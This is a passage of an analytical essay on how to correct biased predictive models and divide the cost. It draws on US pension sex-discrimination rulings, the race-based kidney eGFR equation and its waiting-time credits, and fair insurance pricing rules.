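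The Court also questioned the size of the refund. The lower court had awarded women the whole difference between their contributions and men's, but men had been paying less than they would have under a single rate. If that single rate was 2.5% above what men paid, women had overpaid by about 12.4% of the men's rate, not 14.84%. B's refund likewise is 24,000 if it covers the whole difference between the groups, or 19,200 if it covers only the excess over a single rate.

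### Equal savings and smaller pensions

Five years after *Manhart*, which concerned workers' pension contributions, the U.S. Supreme Court considered their benefits in *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983). Arizona let its employees save part of their pay and, on retirement, use the savings to buy an annuity from one of several insurers. Nathalie Norris, who worked for a state agency, saved $199.50 a month. All the insurers used tables based on sex, so a woman received less each month than a man who had saved the same amount and retired at the same age. One insurer treated every woman as if she were a man six years younger.

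Arizona argued that the two incomes were worth about the same, because the average woman would collect hers for longer. Five of the nine justices rejected this. The incomes are equal in value only if the insurer uses each woman's sex to predict how long she will live, and *Manhart* had ruled that out.

A different majority of five decided what Arizona owed, and only Sandra Day O'Connor was in both majorities. Pensions had to be equal only to the extent that they came from contributions made after the judgment took effect on 1 August 1983. O'Connor was mainly concerned that people had planned their retirement around an expected income, and that a fund might go bankrupt if it had to pay out more than its contributions could support.

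The correction therefore took effect slowly. An insurer could keep using the old tables for the rest of a woman's life on whatever she had saved before August 1983. A worker who was 25 in 1983 might still be drawing a pension in the 2040s that was calculated partly on the old tables. The European unisex insurance ruling similarly exempted existing contracts, and it allowed a transition of nearly two years.

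Lewis Powell's opinion cited estimates by the US Department of Labor of what the possible remedies would cost employers nationally.

| Remedy | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| One table for both sexes, on new contributions only | $85 million to $93 million |
| Women raised to the men's rate, on new contributions only | $428 million to $676 million |
| Women raised to the men's rate, on past contributions too | $817 million to $1.26 billion |

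Making good past losses as well roughly doubles the cost of raising women to the men's rate. A single table for both sexes costs employers far less because men pay for much of it through smaller pensions. O'Connor thought the law allowed employers to choose the single table. So the ruling protected the promises plans had already made to men, but younger men could expect less from their future savings.

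Marshall, writing this time for four justices, wanted to treat contributions made before and after *Manhart* differently. He argued that Arizona should have known after that 1978 decision that unequal pensions were illegal, so it should make up the difference on later contributions. Earlier contributions would count equally only where this didn't break a contract with a male employee. That seems a sensible compromise for other corrections too. If a firm learns of an error in March but doesn't change its prices until December, it has a much weaker case for keeping the money it took in between than the money it took before March.

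Powell thought the ruling on discrimination was a mistake and would harm the people it was supposed to help. After losing in the appeals court, Arizona stopped offering annuities altogether, a levelling down that hurt women as well as men. An employee who wanted an annuity then had to withdraw the savings, pay tax on the whole sum and buy from an insurer that would probably still pay women less.

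Some courts ordered remedies that reached further back. Olson (1984) reports that a federal appeals court ordered a large pension fund for college and private-school staff to pay equal benefits to everyone who had retired since May 1980, including benefits from money they had invested earlier. The fund had offered equality only on contributions made after August 1983, and it planned to appeal to the Supreme Court.

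### When men were the ones underpaid

In *Florida v. Long* (1988), men sought to have their losses made good. Florida's basic pension was the same for both sexes, but a retiree could exchange it for one that also covered a spouse or another beneficiary. Because men had a shorter life expectancy, Florida valued their basic pension at less and gave them a smaller monthly sum in exchange. The state adopted a single table for both sexes immediately after *Norris*, and men who had retired earlier sued for the difference.

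The U.S. Supreme Court refused to adjust the retirees' pensions, even for future months. Florida had funded those pensions on the old assumptions, so the Court treated any increase as retroactive. Under its test for retroactive awards, the Court considers whether the earlier ruling made new law, whether back payments are needed to get employers to comply, and whether they would produce unfair results.

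Florida's pension fund had a surplus and could have paid. The Court thought that requiring it to pay for that reason would penalise prudent management. This reasoning protects carefully managed funds, but people who lost money get nothing back even when the money is available.

Unlike the firm in the price example, the pension plans had predicted each group's costs accurately. The firm's extra charge bought B's members nothing, so their claim to a refund is stronger than the one the Court rejected.

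### How an equation took away waiting time

The US transplant system did make up for a past loss, though with time rather than money. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys filter out of the blood. The estimate, called eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate), falls as the kidneys fail.

An equation published in 1999 raised the estimate of kidney function by 21% for Black patients, on the theory that Black people have more muscle and therefore more creatinine. A later version raised it by 16%. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory as a misconception with no evidence behind it.

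The higher estimate could delay when Black patients started to collect waiting time for a transplant. An adult on the list starts to collect it when the estimate falls to 20 or when regular dialysis begins, whichever comes first. Suppose a patient's estimate is 18 without the race term and 21.8 with the 21% increase. A Black patient with that blood test collected no waiting time, while anyone else with the same test did. Without dialysis, the Black patient had to wait until the unadjusted estimate fell to about 16.5. If kidney function declines by 2 points a year, the drop from 20 to 16.5 takes about 21 months.

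The transplant network banned such equations for its own purposes in July 2022, but candidates already on the list kept their late starting dates. As Poff (2025) explains in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, another rule followed on 5 January 2023. It gave every kidney transplant programme a year to notify its patients, search its list for Black candidates who had lost time, and apply for the time to be restored. Programmes must still do this for people who join the list later.

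To get the credit, a candidate needs an old test result that was above 20 with the race term and would have been 20 or lower without it. Waiting time then runs from the date of that test. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) explains in its patient leaflet that the old test made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were and could have delayed the start of their waiting time.

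Giving candidates back the waiting time they lost is retroactive relief by the standard of the pension cases, since it uses past events to change who gets a kidney in future. Hospitals had relied on the old equation in good faith, and the patients who would now drop down the list had done nothing wrong. But there was no fund to bankrupt, and patients had not been promised a kidney by a certain date. The candidates who had lost time were also still waiting, so giving it back could help them.

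### What the credits achieved

Rohan Khazanchi, who also worked on the lung-function reforms, led a national study of the policy. According to HealthDay (2026), 21,119 candidates received credit between January 2023 and June 2025. The median credit was 1.7 years and the total was 51,061 years, an average of about 2.4 years per candidate. The policy was associated with an immediate increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, and the study found no significant change among other candidates.

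The credit didn't guarantee a kidney. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test*, 7,484 credited candidates, or about 35%, had a transplant during the study.

Other details suggest that the credits caused the increase. Waiting time affects who gets a kidney from a deceased donor, whereas a living donor usually gives to a particular person. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* reports that deceased-donor transplants rose among Black candidates, while living-donor transplants didn't change significantly. In a separate analysis of 166,099 adult candidates, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared the 14 months before the policy with the 14 months after it. The rate of deceased-donor transplants rose for Black candidates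 but not for similar candidates of other races.

After the initial jump, the rate for Black candidates fell by 0.10 transplants per 1,000 listings a month. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, suggests in HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* that the gains flattened because the policy had repaid a "historical debt". That may explain part of the decline, but the rate for other candidates fell just as fast, so a cause that affects everyone on the list is more likely. Black candidates kept their gain relative to other candidates.

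### Whether anyone paid

Garimella also says the policy took nothing from other patients. In a commentary on the study, the physician L. Ebony Boulware concludes that it doesn't seem to have harmed people of other races. These claims are hard to accept literally, because no one has identified any extra kidneys that the credits produced, and a candidate can move up only by passing someone else, as on the lung-transplant list.

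Whether that counts as a cost depends on what it is compared with. Suppose one kidney becomes available each year for three patients, and Ruth should be first, Sam second and Tom third. The race term delays Ruth's starting date and puts her last. The network discovers this after Sam has received the first kidney.

| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | Ruth | Sam | Tom |
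| Error, never corrected | Sam | Tom | Ruth |
| Error, then credit | Sam | Ruth | Tom |

The credit makes Tom wait a year longer than he would have if the network had left the error alone. But he gets his kidney in the third year, the same year he would have got it without the error. He loses only an advantage that the error was about to give him, much as A's members lose a discount that B was funding. Sam got his kidney a year early and keeps it. Ruth still waits a year too long, and no credit can undo that. On a real list, blood type, tissue matching and location also affect who gets each kidney.

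The study's figures give a rough idea of how much other patients lost in this sense. It covered 56,344 Black candidates and 124,970 others. If the extra 5.3 transplants per 1,000 Black listings had all come from the other candidates, their rate would have fallen by less than half as much, because there are more than twice as many of them:

5.3 × 56,344 ÷ 124,970 = about 2.4 per 1,000 listings

HCPLive and HealthDay both give the measured change for the others as 0.6, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from −1.8 to 0.7. An estimate of this kind normally lies near the middle of its interval, which here is −0.55. The correct figure is therefore probably −0.6, and the minus sign was left out.

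A fall of 0.6 would account for about a quarter of what Black candidates gained, and a fall at the lower end of the interval would account for about three quarters. A fall of 2.4, which would account for all of it, is outside the interval. But the gain is uncertain too, with an interval from 3.5 to 7.0. If the gain was 3.5, a fall of 1.6 among the other candidates would account for all of it, and the study can't rule that out. These calculations are approximate because they treat everyone as if they had been on the list throughout, but the results are the same whether the rates are monthly or yearly.

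"No significant change" is therefore compatible with no loss and with a loss that accounts for most of the gain. The study does suggest that any loss per person was small. It is also reassuring that Lyden and colleagues found deaths on the waiting list declining, with no apparent difference between Black and other candidates after the policy began.

A rise in the total number of transplants makes a loss harder to see. Howell (2023), in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, counted all kidney transplants in the year before and the year after the network banned the race term in July 2022. The last column below shows how many transplants each group would have received in the later year if its share of the total had stayed the same.

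| | Year before | Year after | Year after, at the old share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6,961 | 7,910 | 7,645 |
| White | 10,144 | 10,831 | 11,140 |
| Hispanic | 4,970 | 5,418 | 5,458 |
| All others | 2,360 | 2,676 | 2,592 |
| Total | 24,435 | 26,835 | 26,835 |

White patients had 687 more transplants than the year before, but about 309 fewer than they would have had if their share of transplants had stayed the same. Someone who looks only at the first two columns would conclude that every group gained.

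The credits can't explain much of this shift, though. They began almost halfway through the second year, and by early July 2023 only 506 credited candidates had received a transplant. Black patients also made up a slightly larger share of the people joining the list, 30.1% compared with 29.4% the year before.

Patients who received a credit also moved ahead of Black candidates who never received one. Khazanchi told The Philadelphia Inquirer that fewer than one in three Black candidates received a credit, and a first-year analysis reported by the University of Colorado's medical campus, CU Anschutz, found that 32% of Black candidates' listings did. (The 21,119 credits would be 37% of the 56,344 Black candidates in the main study, probably because the study counted only active listings.) The increase of 5.3 is an average across Black candidates with and without a credit.

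### Who missed out

Some Black candidates had no claim to a credit because the race term had never delayed them, and others had lost time but couldn't prove it. Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 Black patients at Northwestern Medicine, the largest transplant centre in Illinois, whom the network had identified as candidates for a credit.

| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received credit | 109 |
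| No qualifying laboratory record | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Removed from the list | 26 |
| Died | 9 |

The 109 patients gained a median of 1.7 years, and 27 of them had received a kidney by July 2024. Almost as many others gained nothing because staff could find no test result from the right period. Some of these patients may have had no earlier result because they learned that they had kidney disease only when they needed emergency dialysis. Others had probably been tested in emergency departments, family doctors' offices or independent laboratories whose records the hospital couldn't see.

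A rule that depends on old records tends to favour people who had regular care in one place. But in Chicago, patients with and without a credit didn't differ clearly in insurance, education or how deprived their neighbourhood was. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference.

A patient's place in the national queue may also depend partly on how many staff the local hospital could spare to search old records. Northwestern assigned staff to go through its records for a year. Studies at two other centres found that 26% of the patients examined received a credit at one and 54% at the other. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* reports that centres have used the policy unevenly, and Khazanchi suspects that some had more resources than others for the search.

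In 2025 a committee of the transplant network proposed tighter rules. As Poff describes them, each programme would have to write down which sources it searches and tell every candidate whether it had found evidence and applied for a credit. The committee considered a standard list of sources but rejected the idea because hospitals have access to different records. The rules would make it easier for patients to notice a missed credit, but they wouldn't help patients whose clinic has closed and thrown away their results.

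The network could instead give a standard credit, such as the median of 1.7 years, to Black candidates whose records are missing. More of the people who lost time would then get some of it back. But it would also move up people who had lost nothing, leaving the patients they overtook worse off than if the error had never happened. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of the missing records would have shown a delay, which Obayemi and colleagues' data can't show.

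Credit for waiting time doesn't help patients who died, became too ill for a transplant, or already received a kidney after extra years on dialysis. Money could reach some of these people or their families. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports on a proposed class action against the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which has run the transplant network under a federal contract. The plaintiffs say UNOS prolonged Black patients' waits by encouraging hospitals to use the flawed adjustment. UNOS has asked to be dropped from the case, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the score.

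If the court agrees, patients would have to seek compensation from the hospitals and laboratories that used the equation. These institutions could argue that they were following national clinical guidelines, a defense similar to the good-faith argument that helped the Los Angeles pension plan keep the women's money.

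## Choosing a rule for dividing the cost

Correcting a model has a cost even when nobody is to blame for the error, and hospitals that used the old kidney equation may well have acted in good faith. In the price example, each of the 800 people in group A pays 100 and costs the firm 110, while each of the 200 in group B pays 140 and costs it 100. Once the firm cuts B's price to 100, it is 8,000 short every year. At least five rules for covering that shortfall have serious arguments for them, and they lead to quite different prices.

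### Each group pays its own cost

Under this rule, A pays 110 and B pays 100. Customers share the cost of each other's bad luck, but nobody subsidises a group with a higher risk. Landes (2013), in *The Normative Foundations of (Social) Insurance*, describes ten merchants who each have a 10% chance of losing a shipment worth $1,000. If each pays $100 into a fund that compensates whoever loses a shipment, each can count on keeping $900. All ten face the same risk, so none expects to pay in more than they get out.

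Strict actuarial fairness would match each customer's premium to their own expected claims. Joachim Baumann and Michele Loi, in a paper reprinted in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, point out that nobody can check this for a single person. The insurer sees only whether the person had an accident, which is largely chance. Its estimate of the risk also depends on which group it places the person in, since a 30-year-old man has one risk as a 30-year-old and another as a man.

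Baumann and Loi therefore look for a test that works on groups. They reject equal average premiums for men and women because the lower-risk sex would subsidise the other, and they think private insurers have no duty to arrange that. They also reject equal average premiums for men and women who ended up with the same claims, because insurance exists to share luck and this test sorts customers by how their luck turned out. They defend a test called sufficiency, which requires that among people who pay the same premium, expected claims are the same in every group. If men and women all pay $800 but the men's expected claims are twice as high, the insurer is like a baker who sells men twice as much bread for the same money.

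The bread comparison is a good argument against charging everyone 108, because group A would get cover worth 110 and group B cover worth 100. But sufficiency only compares people who pay the same price, and nobody in A paid the same price as anybody in B. It would not have detected the firm's original error, and B could have gone on overpaying by 40. The own-cost rule needs group calibration, which also requires each group's price to equal its expected cost. Baumann and Loi accept sufficiency, the weaker test, which lets an insurer charge more than expected claims as long as it does so equally across groups.

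Landes objects that a strictly actuarial scheme leaves existing inequalities in place. If A's members cost more because they can only afford to live beside dangerous roads, an accurate price adds to their disadvantage. American insurers faced this objection when they began to price on credit scores, which predict claims well. According to Barry and Charpentier, insurers took a good score as a sign of careful behaviour. Public representatives replied that the scores predicted who would file a claim after an accident, not who would have one. Policymakers were reluctant to accept that people should pay more because they earned little.

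A later paper, *How Fair Is Actuarial Fairness?* (Landes 2015), treats the matter as part of a wider question about how people should divide the gains and burdens of cooperation. Defenders of own-cost prices can reply that these prices may divide the gains much more equally than a single price does. Suppose everyone values cover at 25% more than its expected cost, so that it is worth 137.50 to a member of A and 125 to a member of B. At own-cost prices, they gain 27.50 and 25. At a single price of 108, they gain 29.50 and 17. This argument is weaker if one group is poor, because poor people may offer little for cover they badly need. Defenders usually add that governments should help the poor through taxes instead of insurance prices, which is persuasive where governments do so.

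### Everyone pays the same

A single price of 108 is a form of risk solidarity, in which low-risk people subsidise high-risk people. Baumann and Loi distinguish this from the sharing of luck, which all insurance involves, and from income solidarity, in which the subsidy goes to people with little money.

The best defence of a single price comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who showed in 1971 that information can leave everyone worse off if it arrives before they have had a chance to insure against what it reveals. Nobody can buy insurance before birth against belonging to a costly group, but a single price has the same effect. Under own-cost pricing, someone who didn't yet know their group would have an 80% chance of paying 110 and a 20% chance of paying 100. The average is 108, and a cautious person would rather pay that for certain.

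A cautious person's preference for pooling the cost grows stronger as the gap between the groups widens. The amount such a person would give up to avoid a small risk grows roughly with the square of what is at stake, so certainty would be worth about 16 times as much if the groups' true costs were 100 and 140 as it would if they were 100 and 110. This argument for pooling is therefore strong for the cost of a serious inherited disease but weak for a difference of 10.

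B's members can fairly object to the single price, because they have already overpaid by 40 a year and would still overpay by 8. Low-cost customers may also leave, as they did with German pensions. Baumann and Loi conclude that a uniform price requires the state to compel people to buy. They think the state can justify this for health care but not for every product.

Insurers may also refuse to cover the costly group. In 1884 Massachusetts banned life insurers from charging Black and White customers different rates. Barry and Charpentier describe how Frederick Hoffman, with support from the insurer Prudential, published a book in 1896 on the higher mortality of Black Americans. Hoffman argued that equal rates would be unfair to White customers, so an insurer could comply with such a law only by refusing to insure Black people. A legislature that wants a single price must therefore also require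 insurers to accept everyone.

People may also take less care when others share the cost. *That's Not Fair* (Chalkias, 2025), a study of an insurance organisation set up by legislation, presents this as a tension that insurers have to manage. Prices based on risk are often unaffordable, but subsidised prices may weaken people's sense of responsibility for containing the risk. One response is to pool only the risks people can't control and charge them for the risks they choose. Barry and Charpentier show that this line is hard to draw. Living on a flood plain may not be a choice for people who can't afford to live elsewhere. As late as 1958, the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that a genetic trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer, in which case smokers' higher costs would have been due to bad luck rather than choice.

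### The worst off come first

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, describe several patterns for a just distribution, including maximin, which makes the worst-off person or group as well off as possible. The argument for it is that the same gain matters more to someone who has little. Unlike a demand for equality, maximin doesn't support levelling down, because making the better-off group worse off counts as an improvement only if the worst-off group benefits.

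Hertweck and colleagues note that nobody can tell whether a distribution satisfies maximin without knowing the alternatives. Suppose customers can't leave and the law caps every price at 120. Under maximin, if B's members are poorer, each member of A pays 120, which brings in 96,000, and each member of B pays 60. If A's members are poorer, each member of B pays 120 and each member of A pays 105. A then keeps half of its old discount, and B's members still overpay by 20 each. Giving priority to the worst off can therefore be a reason to leave half of the error in place.

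Many people will think that result is wrong, partly because a group's average income is a poor guide to its members' incomes. A rich member of B gets the same low price as a poor one. Hertweck and colleagues point out that most theories of justice concern individuals, although John Rawls, who made the worst-off principle famous, illustrated it with the average prospects of social classes. The firm could instead give the discount to people with low incomes in either group. Hertweck and colleagues would then compare the groups to check whether the scheme's mistakes harm one more than the other. But the firm would have to collect income data, which a tax authority already has.

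On a related view, everyone should have enough, whatever others have. Hertweck and colleagues repeat an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive and only 40 units exist. An equal division gives everyone four units, and all ten die, while an unequal one could save eight. The care programme could face the same problem if it took on 15 extra patients. If a patient needs ten hours of a nurse's time a month to benefit and the nurses have 1,000 hours, 115 patients get 8.7 hours each and nobody benefits.

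### Nobody pays more than before

The firm can leave A's price at 100, cut B's to 100 and cover the 8,000 from another source. People make plans around what they pay, and A's members did nothing wrong. Keeping their price the same also removes their reason to oppose the correction, so B may get its lower price sooner.

But the old prices resulted from the error, so they are an odd standard for judging the correction. And if neither the firm nor the taxpayer will pay, the rule prevents any correction, because B's saving can come only from A. Some corrections produce savings that can compensate the losers, as the hospital's better-targeted visits might. The price correction mostly moves 8,000 from A to B, and the only new money available to compensate A is what the firm might gain if B's lower price attracts new customers.

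Whether A has any claim to the price of 100 depends on the period. In many legal systems, someone who receives money by mistake must return it, but may have a defence if they spent it in good faith. This comparison counts against A, because its discount came directly from B. However, A's members accepted a price that the firm offered, rather than receiving money by accident.

Heras, Pradier and Teira (2024) argue in *A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness* that the fair price of a policy is whatever the parties agree on when both are equally uncertain about the insured event. If neither the firm nor its customers suspected the error, the old contracts could pass that test, and A would have nothing to repay. After the discovery, the firm knows more than its customers do. It can't fairly sell B another year at 140 without disclosing the error, and A can't appeal to an agreement that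 predates what the firm now knows. So A's members have a decent claim to keep their price until their contracts end, and to some warning before it changes, but not to have other people fund the discount after that.

A phased change respects this claim without making B wait. In the first year A pays 105, B pays 100 and the firm pays the remaining 4,000. From the second year A pays 110. If the firm phased in B's price cut as well, B would in effect be funding A's adjustment. When the firm pays instead, rivals can't easily lure either group away, because A still gets cover below cost and B pays no more than its own cost.

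### Whoever caused the error pays, or whoever gained from it

In the price example, charging whoever caused the error and charging whoever gained from it give different payers, though people often confuse the two ideas. The firm caused the error but only broke even, while A's members gained 8,000 a year without causing it. The firm could refund B the three-year total of 24,000 from its own money or by collecting 30 from each member of A.

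Making the firm pay gives other firms a reason to test their models, but it doesn't justify a permanent discount for A. A's members would cost 110 to insure even if the firm had never built a model, so charging them 110 isn't a wrong the firm has to put right.

A firm that has to pay may pass the cost on to its customers, though competition limits how much. If it recovered the full 24,000 from its 1,000 customers the following year, each would pay 24, and B's members would fund 4,800 of their own refund. When a public agency is at fault, taxpayers pay. Worse, a firm that has to pay for every error it finds may stop looking. A legislature can partly solve this by making the firm liable from the date when a competent firm would have found the error, so that not looking costs more than looking.

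The rule could also depend less on blame. Baumann and Loi mention François Ewald's history of accident insurance, in which employers and workers continually disputed who was responsible for injuries until insurance let them set money aside for expected accidents. Firms that use predictive models could similarly pay into a fund for corrections. The people harmed would get their money sooner, but careless firms would have less reason to improve unless firms with more errors had to contribute more.

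### Where the answers differ

The table applies each rule to the price example. A plus sign means a group pays more than its own cost, and a minus sign means it pays less.

| Rule | A pays | Against A's cost | B pays | Against B's cost | The firm pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group pays its own cost | 110 | 0 | 100 | 0 | Nothing |
| Everyone pays the same | 108 | −2 | 108 | +8 | Nothing |
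| Worst off first, if B is poorer | 120 | +10 | 60 | −40 | Nothing |
| Worst off first, if A is poorer | 105 | −5 | 120 | +20 | Nothing |
| Nobody pays more than before | 100 | −10 | 100 | 0 | 8,000 every year |
| Whoever caused the error pays | 110 | 0 | 100, and gets 120 back | 0 | 24,000 once |
| Whoever gained pays | 110, plus 30 once | 0 | 100, and gets 120 back | 0 | Nothing |
| Phased, with the firm's help | 105, then 110 | −5, then 0 | 100 | 0 | 4,000 once |

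B's future price ranges from 60 to 120, and A's from 100 to 120. Most of the disagreement is about B's price, because moving cost between the groups changes the amount per person four times as much in B as in A.

The rules also differ in whether their answer depends on the model's error. Suppose the old prices had been right, so that A costs 100 and B costs 140. The total is still 108,000. The single price is still 108, priority to the worst off still gives 120 and 60 or 105 and 120, and protecting everyone's old price still means that someone else must fund any cut for B. Only the own-cost rule and the rules about cause and gain change their answer, and they now leave the prices alone. The argument for a single price therefore doesn't depend on the model's mistake, even when someone defends that price as a way to correct it.

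### Carrying out a division with little distortion

A firm that has chosen a rule still has to turn it into prices. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich, 2026) divides this work into three decisions.

1. Classification decides which customers get the same price.
2. Pooling turns the individual risks in each class into one figure, usually their average.
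3. Transfers add a surcharge to some classes and a rebate to others. They are balanced if they add up to zero over all customers.

The plus and minus columns of the table show transfers. Under the single price, a rebate of 2 for 800 people and a surcharge of 8 for 200 people each total 1,600, so they balance. A rebate of 10 for everyone in A has no matching surcharge, so the firm or someone else has to supply the 8,000.

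This is easy when the firm may charge by group. When the law forbids it, as European law does for sex, the firm has to work through other variables, and those can act as substitutes for sex. In 2022 Wüthrich, Mathias Lindholm and two co-authors proposed discrimination-free pricing to prevent this. It uses the same idea as Pope and Sydnor's method. The insurer estimates the cost of each combination of car and sex, then averages over the sexes with the same weights for every car:

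price for a car = men's share of all customers × cost of men with that car + women's share × cost of women with that car

In the earlier fast-car example, being a man added 100 to the cost of any car, and the averaged prices happened to cover all claims. Usually they don't. Suppose men with fast cars cost 600 instead of 500, while women with fast cars and men with slow cars still cost 400 and women with slow cars 300. Of the 100 men, 80 have fast cars, as do 20 of the 100 women. Total claims are 88,000, but the averaged prices of 500 for fast cars and 350 for slow ones bring in only 85,000. The averages give men and women equal weight, even though most men drive fast cars, where being a man adds the most to the cost. The insurer has to rebalance its prices to recover the missing 3,000.

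| | Fast car | Slow car | Income | Men's part of the 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex simply dropped | 560 | 320 | 88,000 | – |
| Discrimination-free, unbalanced | 500 | 350 | 85,000 | – |
| Add 15 to every price | 515 | 365 | 88,000 | 1,500 |
| Raise every price by about 3.5% | 518 | 362 | 88,000 | 1,659 |
| Give men a weight of 60% instead of 50% | 520 | 360 | 88,000 | 1,800 |

All three ways of rebalancing keep the extra charge for a fast car well below the 240 that results from dropping sex. But they split the 3,000 differently between men and women, so choosing among them also means deciding who pays.

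Hansen and colleagues work through a larger motor insurance example, with figures invented to illustrate the mathematics. Each customer has a risk price, which is what the insurer would charge for that customer's risk alone. There are eight risk prices, from 88 to 116 in steps of 4. Three equally large protected groups have average risk prices of 98, 100.76 and 105.72. The insurer merges neighbouring price levels into four classes, so that a customer's price reveals a little less about their group.

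| Risk prices in the class | Average | Transfer | Price charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 and 92 | 90.17 | −0.70 | 89.47 |
| 96 and 100 | 98.07 | −0.15 | 97.92 |
| 104 and 108 | 105.90 | +0.25 | 106.16 |
| 112 and 116 | 113.69 | +0.69 | 114.38 |

Without the transfers, the lowest-risk group would pay 0.20 more per person than its own risk, and the highest-risk group would pay 0.23 less. Pooling causes this because, within each class, members of the lowest-risk group are more often at the lower of the two levels. With the transfers, the average gap is zero for all three groups. Individual customers still pay a few units more or less than their own risk price, and the average squared gap grows from 3.97 to 4.20, but this increase of about 6% is small enough to accept for removing the subsidies between groups.

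With only two classes, the insurer can't remove every overcharge and undercharge, because it has two prices to set and three groups to satisfy. Before any transfers, the lowest-risk group overpays by 1.06 and the highest-risk group underpays by 1.12. The balanced transfers that make the groups' positions most alike leave them at +0.14, −0.21 and +0.06. The insurer can instead reduce the largest overcharge to 0.11, but the groups' positions then differ slightly more. It therefore has to choose a rule again partway through the calculation, since the first option favours equality and the second favours the worst-off group.

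Coarse price classes can make transfers extremely expensive. Hansen and colleagues prove this with a two-group example, which the following numbers fit. Two groups are equally large, and each member costs 90 in one and 110 in the other. The insurer may use only two equally large price classes, and members of the cheaper group make up 55% of the first class and 45% of the second. For each group to pay its own cost on average, the insurer would have to charge the first class, half of all customers, nothing and the second class 200. An insurer in that position should leave its prices unchanged and let a fund or the tax system pay the disadvantaged group.

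Transfers also balance only for the customers used to calculate them. When Hansen and colleagues changed the groups' shares from a third each to 50%, 30% and 20%, the insurer could still give all three groups the same average deviation from their risk prices, but it could no longer make that deviation zero. A firm that expects some customers in group A to leave should calculate its transfers for the customers it expects to keep.

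### Two doubts about asking the question at all

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that researchers who ask whether an algorithm is fair are studying the wrong object. What happens to people depends on the organisation that uses the algorithm, and equal statistics can hide a system that shouldn't exist. In 2016, ProPublica found that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending in the United States, had a false positive rate almost twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Narayanan notes that even if ProPublica had found no difference, it would still be an open question whether the state may detain people for crimes they haven't committed.

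Narayanan also gives the example of hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let outsiders test whether the products predict job performance. One video-interview tool gave the same recording a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Dividing such a tool's mistakes equally between men and women would be a waste of effort.

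The same criticism applies to everything in this section, since the insurer could divide its 8,000 fairly and then refuse valid claims. Amsterdam's welfare recipients made a similar point when they asked the city to stop building its model rather than balance its errors. An organisation should decide whether to use a model before it decides who pays for correcting it. But as long as the firm sells insurance, someone has to bear the 8,000, and refusing to discuss it leaves the cost with B. Narayanan also writes that decisions about scarce resources rarely have a neutral solution, and that how far to go in correcting a disparity is a political question. That is a reason to debate these rules openly rather than let an engineer pick one by choosing a setting in a software library.

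The economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe argued in a 2021 paper that common definitions of fairness take the decision-maker's aim for granted. By those definitions, a lender that predicts repayment perfectly and maximises its profit is fair, whatever happens to the people it turns away. Kasy and Abebe would instead look at how an algorithm changes inequality and who has the power to choose its aim.

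The table gives this complaint some support, because the firm bears no cost in five of its eight rows. Discussing only how much A and B should bear assumes that the firm should bear nothing. The care score is an even better example because it was accurate about spending, which is what matters to an organisation that wants to save money.

Still, a rule that suits the decision-maker can also be right. Own-cost pricing leaves the firm no better or worse off, and it saves each member of B 40 a year. A firm that only breaks even has no profits from the error to give back, and it might stop selling cover if it had to pay 8,000 every year. Kasy's argument is most useful as a check. If a firm proposes the rule that is cheapest for itself, someone else should examine its reasons.

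### Features of a case that favour one rule over another

How badly people need the good probably matters most. If A's members can do without the cover, charging each group its own cost is hard to object to. If going without means untreated illness, the case is strong for a shared price or public money, and for making membership compulsory so that the scheme holds together. For the same reason, patients who already have a care place should keep it until their treatment ends, even if the provider has to buy 15 more for a while. New applicants have no place to lose, so the provider can rank them by the corrected scores from the start.

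Where customers can leave, competition limits the firm to charging each group its own cost or funding a rebate itself, unless a law also binds its rivals. An agency can impose any of the rules on people who can't leave, such as welfare applicants. It therefore has more freedom to choose a rule and more reason to explain its choice, since the people who lose by it can't go elsewhere.

Whether the firm was at fault mainly affects who should pay for past overcharges and for the transition. A firm that ignored warnings should refund B and pay for A's period of adjustment. If it corrected the error as soon as anyone could have found it, the case for a full refund is weaker, as it was for the Los Angeles pension plan. In both cases, the long-run cost of A's cover is the same.

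How much a correction changes each person's price depends on the sizes of the groups. In the price example, A is large, so an increase of 10 each pays for a cut of 40 each. Now suppose the undercharged group is the small one. Its 200 members pay 100 and cost 140, while the other 800 people pay 110 and cost 100. Income and costs are both 108,000, as before, and the cross-subsidy is still 8,000. But own-cost pricing would raise the small group's price by 40% to save everyone else 10. A single price of 108 or a slow transition looks much more reasonable here. Spending 4,000 to halve the increase for a year would save each member of the small group 20, compared with 5 for each member of A in the earlier example.

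## Recording the decision so that others can judge it

Members of group A who see their price rise from 100 to 110 can't tell whether the firm has repaired an error, started to subsidise someone else or simply raised its profit. The firm may have chosen its rule with care, but outsiders can't check that unless it writes the decision down. A useful record contains:

1. the error, in units that the people affected would recognise, and the evidence for it
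2. the cause of the error
3. the corrections the organisation considered, including doing nothing, and its reasons for rejecting the others
4. a table of gains and losses for each group
5. who pays, and the rule that justifies this choice
6. who made the decision, who objected and why
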